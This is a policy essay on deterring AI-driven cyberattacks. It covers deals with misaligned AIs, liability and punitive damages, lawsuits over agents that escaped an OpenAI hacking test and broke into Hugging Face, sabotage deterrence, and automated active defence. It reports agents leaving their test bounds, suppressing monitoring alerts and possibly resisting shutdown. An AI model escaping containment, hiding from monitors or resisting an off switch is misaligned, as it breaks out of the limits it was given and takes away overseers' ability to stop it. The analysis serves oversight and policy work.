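Caution makes a weak AI willing to settle for very little, but it makes much less difference once the AI is likely to win. *Making deals with early schemers* likewise concedes that AIs powerful enough to take over probably won't want a deal.

An AI also needs a larger offer if it doubts that people will keep their promise. If the cautious AI has a 10% chance of winning and thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their promise, the smallest offer it will accept rises from 1% to 4%. If it has the same doubt but a 50% chance of winning, it will accept nothing less than everything.

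So it matters who makes the promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that developers, safety researchers or private funders could arrange on their own, on the expectation that governments will show little interest. A developer can promise an AI computing time on its own servers, but it cannot promise that a government will let the AI keep running.

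## Can the people behind AI systems be deterred instead?

A threat may strongly influence the company that built an AI system even if it has no effect on the system itself. Developers have money and customers to lose, and their managers can go to prison, as can most operators and the people who rent them servers. Fear of a penalty can make all of these people more careful, even if they aren't planning an attack, when they decide how securely to isolate a test, how many permissions to give an agent and whether to stop a run after an alarm.

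### How liability creates care

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If it doesn't have to pay, its victims bear the cost. California's attorney general argued in the state Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

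Suppose a developer plans a hacking test with a 10% chance that the agents escape and do $50m of damage to other people. Better isolation would cost $2m and cut the chance to 2%, preventing $4m of damage on average. It is therefore worth buying, and a developer that always had to pay for the damage would buy it.

But victims don't always find out who harmed them. If they trace only one incident in four, a developer that pays only for the damage expects the isolation to save it $1m, and does without. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), two scholars of law and economics, give the remedy in *Punitive Damages*. Courts should set damages at

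D = H / q

Here H is the harm and q is the chance that a court holds the company liable. If q is one in four, damages must be four times the harm. On average, the company then pays nothing for three of every four incidents and four times the harm for the other, so its average payment equals the harm it does.

| Situation | Payment when a court holds the developer liable | Expected saving from better isolation | Is it worth $2m to the developer? |
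|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | No |
| Victims trace every incident, damages equal the harm | $50m | $4m | Yes |
| Victims trace one in four, damages equal the harm | $50m | $1m | No |
| Victims trace one in four, damages are four times the harm | $200m | $4m | Yes |
| The same, but the developer has only $60m | $60m | $1.2m | No |

A court would have to estimate q, and nobody has good figures for AI incidents. The US Supreme Court has also limited the multiple, indicating in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Including compensation, the total would then rarely exceed ten times the harm, so the rule can work fully only if victims trace at least one incident in ten. Better tracing would help even when it leads to no arrests, because it reduces the damages needed to make a company careful.

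### Where the threat of damages fails

The last row of the table shows what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it has, so if victims trace one incident in four, a developer with $1bn is fully deterred only from harms of up to $250m. That is far less than the estimated $10bn of damage NotPetya did.

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand precautions. But a catastrophe could be too large for any insurer to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests making developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages after smaller incidents that could have been much worse. If an escape did $1m of damage and had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $100bn, the expected damage from the larger disaster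 would be $10m, so the developer should pay $11m in total. The idea suits the Hugging Face break-in, where the known damage was modest. But a court would have to estimate the expected damage from a disaster that didn't happen, and even in this example the punitive damages are ten times the actual damage, which exceeds the nine-to-one limit.

Damages cannot deter an attacker whom nobody can find, because when q is zero, no multiple of the harm is large enough. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how quickly the number of agents can outgrow the number of people responsible for them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days of its launch in January 2026, and about 17,000 people controlled them.

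Happe and colleagues find that responsibility for a hacking agent spreads across its user, the makers of the tool and the makers of the model, so the law can look for someone easier to reach than the user. A server company or model provider is usually easier to find than its criminal customers. But threatening the company is useful only if it could have noticed the attack, and a company that is liable for everything its customers do may turn away legitimate security researchers.

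Liability also works better against accidents than against crime. It might persuade companies to have a person approve an agent's riskier actions. Happe and colleagues point out that this approval step stops well-meaning operators from doing harm by mistake, but doesn't stop attackers, who will approve the harmful actions themselves.

A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model after releasing it. Penalizing the developer later may make it more cautious about its next release, but doesn't make the existing model any safer. A court will also find it hard to decide how much of the blame belongs to the developer if someone else removed the model's safeguards.

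The penalty can also encourage secrecy. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, when the victim was unaware of it. If a company makes a similar discovery, the harm is $10m, and damages are four times the harm, confessing costs $40m. If there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out anyway, keeping quiet costs $4m on average. A higher multiple raises both figures in proportion, so keeping quiet still costs a tenth as much.

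A court or legislature could fix this by charging companies less for incidents they report themselves. If confessing cost only $10m, the company would do better to confess as long as the damages for a concealed incident were above $100m. The company could still avoid the dilemma by keeping fewer records, so the law would also have to require the records.

### Legal action against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after an investigation that began in the summer. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. The other is public nuisance, a doctrine governments have traditionally used against dangers such as pollution. Neither requires Bonta to prove that anyone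 at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face.

Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and that the company deceived the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

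Bonta wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a violation means a loss of control, 80 of them come to $200,000, which is too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about deceptive sales, California's highest court counted one violation for each person deceived. At that rate, misleading a million people would cost $2.5bn. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants the court to make the company give up profits from its risky practices too. Those orders could matter more than the penalties.

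Other American authorities have not gone as far. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls broke consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

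There is at least one civil claim besides California's. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a suit based on the claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

It is unclear whether anyone has opened a criminal case in the United States. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). By 10 November he was avoiding the question of whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown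 after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

That day his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

These plans follow the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The review judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also recommended encouraging AI companies to set up research in Australia "to maximise leverage" over them. A government can threaten a foreign company only with losses it can impose, and Australia can impose only small losses on most AI developers.

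### Have companies changed their behaviour?

OpenAI has changed some of its practices. It told Boone that since July it had strengthened its safeguards, published a technical report and an independent one, and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. It also set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

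It is much harder to show that legal risk was the reason. OpenAI stopped using the main model involved on 25 July, before California announced its formal investigation in August. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, it would have had good reasons to stop, since the agents were attacking its own systems and its customers were watching.

OpenAI waited four weeks before telling the Australian agency about the Medicare breach, and for part of that time it was already under formal investigation in California. This delay is evidence against legal pressure having a strong effect, at least on openness. The investigation may have had no influence on the delay, or it may have made the company more cautious about admitting things.

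Openness can also hurt a developer in court. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. He would have had less to cite if OpenAI had published nothing, although he also accuses the company of withholding information.

Older evidence suggests that legal duties can slightly reduce harm from computer break-ins. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people when their data was stolen. The laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. Some of that reduction may have come from people protecting themselves after they were told, rather than from companies taking more care.

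The incidents may also change what courts expect companies to foresee. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that attacks by AI agents will come to count as foreseeable. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The next developer whose agents escape will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

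### Whose intent was it?

Criminal law is poorly suited to an attack that nobody ordered. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) calls the question legally untested. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Another part of the law covers reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test. The agents had identified Hugging Face as out of bounds, but software can't be a defendant, and a company's criminal intent normally has to come from its people.

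In 1988 Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread out of control and infected thousands of computers. He argued that he hadn't meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the law at the time did not also require him to intend the damage. The same reasoning would cover whoever runs "exploit_agent", even if that person never picks a target, but not OpenAI, which had not meant its agents to enter anyone else's computers.

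A prosecutor might argue instead that OpenAI deliberately avoided learning the truth, which American courts can treat as knowledge. Staff continued the tests despite two warnings before the break-in, but they made repairs after the second, which suggests they expected the isolation to hold. Senator Josh Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" when he opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Even if he is right, recklessness isn't enough to prove intentional access.

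Australian law comes a little closer, because courts can find a company's intent in a corporate culture that tolerated the offence. But someone, normally an employee, officer or agent in the legal sense, must still have committed the forbidden act, and an AI agent is none of these.

The review recommends a new offence that would avoid the problem. A company would commit a crime if its AI model did harm that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. Tony Burke, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

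Penalizing operators for failing to take "reasonable steps" deters better than penalizing intent, because even a careless operator decides how much to spend on precautions. The deterrent effect depends on what counts as reasonable steps. If courts accept extensive written safety policies as sufficient, companies will write them, whether or not the policies make their systems safer.

### Governments that deploy agents or tolerate them

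Autonomy does not weaken a government's responsibility for the agents its own forces run. But Nayak and colleagues think it makes it harder to hold individuals responsible, for the same reason as in computer-crime law. They cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who wants states to pay for harm done by autonomous weapons because there may be no person with the necessary intent.

The excuse in the researchers' draft treaty depends partly on how much human control a state had kept. They score control from 0 to 1, based on how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict, override and audit it, and how much time it has to step in. For a purely civilian target such as a hospital, the required score is 0.98. The best of the eleven real operations they studied scores 0.66, and a hypothetical well-run system scores 0.91, so a state could hardly ever use the excuse after hitting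 a hospital. But the researchers chose the weights in the score themselves, and states that dislike the result could argue for different ones.

A state may also tolerate an agent that someone else runs from its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of another state. Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace.

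The word "knowingly" matters a lot for AI agents, which may run on rented servers in many countries at once. Location is also weak evidence of guilt, as Baliga and colleagues warned. A victim could address both problems by sending the host government the server's address and asking it to act. If the government then does nothing, it can no longer claim it didn't know, and the victim doesn't need to know who started the agent.

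Governments also have power over domestic developers that foreign victims lack. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an American export-control order, in force when they wrote in July 2026, that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, which in practice disabled the models for every customer. The government did not need to prove that Anthropic had harmed anyone. The American government therefore has the means to restrain AI companies if other countries can make it care about attacks by American AI agents.

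### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to deter one another from building the most dangerous AI systems. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the state to control the superintelligence or to lose control of it.

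A rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, perhaps by spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states can already do much of this. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify what they are doing.

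This is mostly deterrence by denial, because the state expects its project to fail. The approach avoids some of the difficulties of deterring AI systems and unknown hackers. The threat is aimed at a government, which can understand it and has a lot to lose. A large data centre is also hard to hide, and nobody has to trace an attack afterwards.

Critics mainly doubt that a rival would know when to act. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, a 2025 essay, points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and largely out of sight. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, and one that acts sooner may attack a harmless project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the general aim but proposes setting the red line earlier, before AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

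In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction discourages both sides from striking first, but MAIM depends on one side being ready to strike first. They also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, which could protect its computers or spread them out.

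The importance of this second doubt depends on whether sabotage can outpace repair. In a hypothetical case, a project needs 12 months of work and each successful act of sabotage destroys three months of it. If a rival tries once a month and succeeds 20% of the time, it removes an average of 0.6 months of progress each month, so the project takes about 30 months instead of 12. At a 40% success rate, sabotage destroys more work on average than the project completes. A state might well accept the delay at the 20% rate, particularly if it thinks the rival will eventually run out of ways to get in.

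Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence has often worked without perfectly clear limits and that rivals can spy on AI companies easily enough to notice a serious bid for dominance. The critics are more convincing on timing, because a state that doesn't know when its rivals will strike also doesn't know what to refrain from. But uncertainty can also make a government cautious, and the proposal may be more useful as a reason to negotiate inspections than as a plan for sabotage.

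Even a successful version would do little to prevent attacks like those of 2025 and 2026, which used models that already existed or were in ordinary development. It might lead to more attacks, since most of its early steps are themselves cyberattacks and governments would want capable agents to carry them out. It would also make accidents more dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own internal systems, and a government expecting sabotage could easily have blamed a rival.

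## If deterrence fails, is active response the only defence left?

Active response means acting against an attack that is under way, or against the servers and accounts behind it. A short argument makes it the only defence against attacks run by AI:

1. Defence consists of deterrence, hardening and active response.
2. Deterrence fails against people who attack with AI agents and against AI systems that attack on their own.
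3. Hardening always leaves gaps.
4. So only active response remains.

Even if the other three statements were true, it would not follow that active response is the only defence left. An imperfect defence still stops some attacks. No security team catches every intruder, so rejecting hardening because it is imperfect would mean rejecting active response too.

The term "active response" also covers very different actions, from a company disconnecting an infected laptop to a government wiping a server in another country. Hardly anyone objects to disconnecting the laptop. The argument matters because people could use it to justify wiping the server, or letting an AI system decide to do so without anyone's approval.

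### Defences missing from the argument

Deterrence can restrain a government that fears war, an amateur within reach of the police, or a company that could lose a lawsuit. It works badly against criminals in safe havens and AI systems that have escaped, so defenders need other defences mainly against those attackers.

The list of defences is also incomplete because it omits resilience, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, gives the example of Ukraine, which moved critical government data into commercial data centres abroad during the Russian invasion of 2022, so that an attack on servers in Kyiv could no longer destroy the only copy. Resilience helps much less against spying, because a backup cannot make stolen information secret again.

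Defenders can also limit attackers' resources. A model provider can check who its customers are and keep its best hacking models for approved defenders. If a provider had cancelled the access keys behind "exploit_agent", for example, the agent's builders would have had only the models they hosted themselves. Companies that rent out computing power can turn away suspicious customers, and cryptocurrency exchanges can refuse to convert stolen money. Attackers can get round such checks with stolen accounts or open-weight models, but doing so slows them down and sometimes exposes them.

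Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, collects the views of security experts who think that familiar methods can largely control AI attackers. Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wants companies to monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and look for unusual behaviour, even if this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might soon build a botnet capable of taking over the internet, objecting that the chief executive had not explained how the botnet would survive or escape the police.

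Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because the machines they need exist almost only in data centres. That is too confident, since an escaped model might rent or break into a data centre, and smaller models run on much cheaper machines. A model can also do damage without copying itself. OpenAI was still running the model whose agents broke into Hugging Face. But if Tait is right about the machines, the most capable attackers will be running in data centres, whose owners can switch them off.

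These are opinions rather than test results. Familiar methods also help only if people act on them. For example, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but staff let the test continue.

### The strongest case for active response

The best argument for active response starts with zero-days, because nobody can install a patch that does not exist. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts the zero-days that Google knew attackers had exploited in each of the past three years. Otto reports Google's figures for 2026.

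| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| 2026, before August | – | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

AI has probably contributed to the rise. The Next Web describes a case in which criminals with a record of mass attacks used an AI model to find a zero-day, a logic error that ordinary scanning tools would not flag. Google discovered the exploit and told the software's maker before the criminals could use it widely. If such discoveries become routine, more intruders will get in through flaws that nobody has had a chance to fix, and defenders will have to catch them once they are inside.

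Attackers are also exploiting known flaws sooner. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that one group was attacking a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure in February, and that five more groups were doing so within a week. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. In a test by Anthropic, its Mythos model took about half an hour to write a first working demonstration of an attack on a Windows flaw.

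Defenders are much slower. The telecoms company Verizon found in its 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws that the American government lists as under attack. If they patch at a steady rate, 95% of these flaws are still unpatched when an attack comes after four days, and 99% when it comes after 20 hours.

Faster exploits matter most to organisations that patch quickly, because slow ones were exposed anyway. A company that installs every patch within two days is safe from an attack that takes four days to arrive, but an attacker who needs only 20 hours has up to 28 hours to get in. Patching faster would shorten that window. Until the company finishes patching, it has to watch for intruders or take the exposed system offline.

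The makers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, patched two serious flaws on 21 October 2026. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work and were probably AI-generated. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no known mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Defenders got through the first days by patching and restricting access, without attacking anyone.

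### What the counts leave open

The zero-day figures include only detected attacks, and August was a single month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, but Greig quotes the group as attributing the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The group counted 141 exploited flaws of all kinds between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

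The numbers only partly support them. If attackers exploited 11 zero-days a month from January to July, the total for the eight months was about 99, or 70% of the 141 exploited flaws. The share was 71% in 2025. If Google counted both years the same way, zero-days have grown about as fast as other exploited flaws.

Attackers use very few of the flaws that people find. Greig reports that researchers and companies disclosed 5,045 flaws in January, 10,740 in August, and more than 67,000 in the year by late September. The 141 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited are about 0.2% of that total. A company that can predict even roughly which flaws attackers will choose can fix those first. The doubling of monthly disclosures is also partly good news for defenders, because nobody can save a flaw for a surprise attack once the software maker has learned about it and fixed it.

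There is some evidence that hardening works even against skilled attackers. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of exploited zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think that better browser security explains at least part of the fall, although attackers may also have become better at hiding. In several attacks discovered in 2025, the attackers had to exploit three or more flaws in a row to reach their goal.

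AI can speed up hardening as well. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American military research agency, automated systems found 86% and fixed 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $152. But somebody still has to install the fixes, and a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever a patch arrives. For organisations like that, a tool that tests whether an update will break anything may be more useful than another tool for finding flaws.

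Defenders can respond only to intrusions they detect, and many attackers get in through devices that are hard to monitor. Most routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Just over half of the 2025 zero-day attacks that Google attributed to government spies used flaws in such equipment. Defenders therefore have to rely on hardening these devices or replacing them.

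The tools that AI-run attackers use are easier to see, at least for now. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that these tools still depend mainly on stolen passwords and unpatched systems and leave obvious traces. One of them, the open-source ARTEX, has spread so quickly that the FBI issued an alert about it in November. Google expects such tools to become stealthier as the models behind them improve, which would make active response harder.

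### How the layers combine

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts against a group of companies. Hardening stops 99% of them, so 1,000 get through. The companies can then hire responders who stop 90% of the remaining attacks, or improve their hardening until it stops 99.9% of all attempts. Either choice leaves 100 successful attacks.

In general, the number of successful attacks is

N × (1 − h) × (1 − r)

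Here N is the number of attempts, h is the share that hardening stops, and r is the share of the rest that responders stop.

| Hardening stops | Responders stop | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 1,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 100 |
| 99.9% | None | 100 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10 |
| None | 90% | 10,000 |
| None | 99.9% | 100 |

Active response is least able to cope when it is the only defence. If decent hardening stops all but 1,000 of 100,000 attacks, responders who catch 90% of the rest let 100 through. Without hardening, responders would face all 100,000 and have to catch 99.9% of them to do as well.

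The choice of which improvement to buy depends on what each one costs. Raising hardening from 99% to 99.9% means closing nine-tenths of the remaining gaps, which may be the most expensive to close. The same calculation can include the other defences. If model providers and cloud companies halved the number of attempts, successful attacks would halve too, and good backups would reduce the damage from each one.

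The formula is less reassuring for an organisation that a determined attacker has singled out. If all 100,000 attempts hit one power company and a single intrusion is enough, it makes little difference whether 1,000 or 100 would succeed. The company has to assume that an attacker will get in, so it needs both active response and resilience.

### Attackers who learn

The table assumes that attempts are independent, so that each has a 1% chance of getting past the hardening regardless of what happened in the others. This assumption does not hold for an AI agent that learns from its failures.

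Suppose the companies all use the same software, which always blocks 99 of 100 attack methods but has no protection against the other one. An attacker who picks methods at random still gets about 1,000 of 100,000 attempts through. An attacker who tries each method in turn finds the gap by the 100th attempt and uses it from then on, so at least 99,901 attempts get through. If responders still stop 90% of the attempts that get through, about 10,000 attacks succeed, compared with about 100 for the random attacker.

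Better hardening only delays this attacker. If the software blocked 999 of 1,000 methods, the attacker would need at most 1,000 attempts to find the gap, which might take an AI agent a few minutes. But if defenders notice the intrusions and close the gap everywhere after the first 50, the remaining attempts fail. Defenders who only harden their systems don't learn from early intrusions in this way, so attackers can practise for as long as they like. This is a better argument for active response than the one in the premises.

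Responders can fail in the same way. If an attacker finds a technique that their monitoring doesn't detect, responders may miss every attack that uses it. The attackers who get past good hardening are also likely to be more skilled than average. If responders stop only half of the 1,000 intruders in the original example, because the other half know how to avoid them, 500 attacks succeed.

A second layer of defence also adds little if the same intruder can take it over, as AI agents usually did in the experiment by Balassone and colleagues. It is therefore worth running the monitoring on separate machines with separate passwords, so that one break-in doesn't defeat both layers.

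### What each kind of response requires

| Response | What the defender must identify | How quickly it usually has to happen | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine or blocking a connection | The machine or connection | Seconds to minutes | The owner of the network |
| Disabling a stolen account or password | The account | Minutes | The service that issued it |
| Stopping the model behind an agent | The session or customer account | Minutes to hours | The model provider |
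| Taking down a server or web domain | The server or domain, with evidence of misuse | Hours to weeks | The hosting company or a court |
| Breaking into a server abroad to disable it | The server, its rightful owner and any government involved | Hours to months | A government, which may also need the host country's consent |

Defenders can take most of these steps without knowing who the attacker is. Hugging Face contained its intruder before learning that the agents were OpenAI's, though it was partly lucky because many of the agents' runs had ended early. Replacing the exposed passwords would have been right whether the intruder was a criminal, a spy or a laboratory's runaway test.

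Slow attribution weakens deterrence much more than it weakens active response. A government has to know who is responsible for an attack before it can punish them, but a defender can often stop the attack knowing only which machine or account it is coming from.

This advantage shrinks once defenders act outside their own networks. Attackers often work through other people's computers. A defender who wipes the server behind an attack may destroy a hospital's records while the attacker moves to another machine. If the server belongs to a foreign army, wiping it could start a much larger conflict. The defender therefore has to know who owns the machine and who is using it, which brings back most of the difficulties of attribution.

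Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, would draw the legal line in the same place. Governments would decide in advance when companies may take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending an agent. Entering an adversary's system, or one in a third country, would always need a government's permission.

### How much autonomy does a defender need?

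The fastest defences are fixed rules, so keeping up with an autonomous attacker does not require an autonomous AI. A program with no goal of its own can almost instantly disconnect any computer that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, or lock an account that logs in from two continents within an hour.

Other tasks, such as sorting real threats from routine alerts, need some judgement but not much freedom. The AI agents that Hugging Face used in its investigation chose their own steps but only analysed records of the attack. A mistake would have misled the investigators without damaging anyone's computer.

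A goal-directed agent is most useful when an intruder keeps changing tactics in a large network and no rule covers its next move. Even then, defenders can limit the agent to a list of reversible actions on their own machines and require human approval for anything else. Human approval is sometimes fast enough. OpenAI's agents needed most of 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, which would have given someone on a night shift time to act on an early alert.

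Autonomy saves the least time in operations against foreign servers, because getting permission usually takes longer than the technical work. Autonomous counterattack would be easiest to justify against a hypothetical AI that copies itself to new servers every hour, leaving each one before a government could approve an operation against it. Even then, the companies that own the servers could shut them down faster than a government could break into them, and without a goal-directed agent. Autonomous counterattack would be the last resort for machines whose owners refuse to act or cannot be found.

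### Errors, escalation and the off switch

Even a small error rate can cause an automated defender to make many mistakes. Suppose a large company has a million logins a day, of which 100 are by intruders. Its system locks out 90% of the intruders and wrongly locks out 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore locks out 90 intruders and about 1,000 innocent users, so more than nine in ten lockouts are mistakes.

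If each of those users loses ten minutes, the company loses about 167 hours of work a day, which may be acceptable if it stops 90 intruders. The same error rate would be intolerable in a system that deleted data on other people's servers. A defender needs to be more accurate when its mistakes do more harm or are harder to reverse.

Defensive software can do serious damage even when no one is attacking. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The software could do this because it had deep access to the machines it protected, as an AI defender would. An attacker could also provoke mistakes, for example by staging an intrusion so that a hospital's defences shut down the hospital's own network.

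Escalation is the main danger of acting abroad. Just Security describes how an autonomous operation might spread too far, or look like an attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and cause a crisis before anyone could explain what had happened. It recommends that senior officials approve high-risk operations and put their assessment of the risks in writing. It also warns that agents built to defeat other people's defences are the most likely to be able to resist being switched off. A government that built one to hunt runaway AI might therefore create another runaway AI.

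Making a defender impossible to override would prevent an attacker from disabling it through a captured off switch, but it would also prevent anyone from stopping its mistakes. Nayak and colleagues' score for human control gives the greatest weight, 0.30 out of 1, to the ability to stop a system in real time. They justify this partly by the European Union's AI Act, which requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk AI systems.

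A system that nobody could stop would score at most 0.70 on this scale, even if its operators understood, predicted and audited it perfectly. That is below the 0.875 required when a target has an 85% chance of being civilian. This fits the common intuition that good records are a poor substitute for being able to stop a machine.

A defender has better ways to protect an off switch than removing it. They can require two people in different places to approve any change to the system, or make the agent's permissions expire every few hours unless somebody renews them. An expiry date works even if an attacker cuts off communications. The makers of Stuxnet, for example, programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012 without further instructions.

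### American and British policy

The United States has moved towards more active operations. Its March 2026 Cyber Strategy promises to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", Just Security reports. The strategy also calls on the government to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, according to *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026).

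On 12 August, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) set up a programme in which approved American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' computers. The companies act for the government and under its control, and they do not gain a general right to hack back.

Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve every operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company must stop and report at once if it discovers that it has mistakenly hit an American or a computer in the United States. The departments may require a company to put up at least $1m, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

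The rule on attribution is the weakest safeguard. Officials must assume that a foreign group is not part of a government, or wholly under a government's direction, unless clear intelligence shows that it is. A contractor that works for several clients, like the Nanjing company behind the QTFY group, might therefore count as a criminal gang even if it was spying for the Chinese army at the time. China would probably not see an attack on the company as police work. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that the programme prompted warnings about escalation and attribution.

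In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Harding (2026) thinks that the programme sends adversaries an important signal, but that its success will depend on how officials carry it out and how much risk companies will accept. The departments had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, and their first report on the programme is due in February 2027. The public text of the memorandum does not mention AI agents. It requires officials to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, but the requirement for written approval rules out an agent that picks its own foreign targets.

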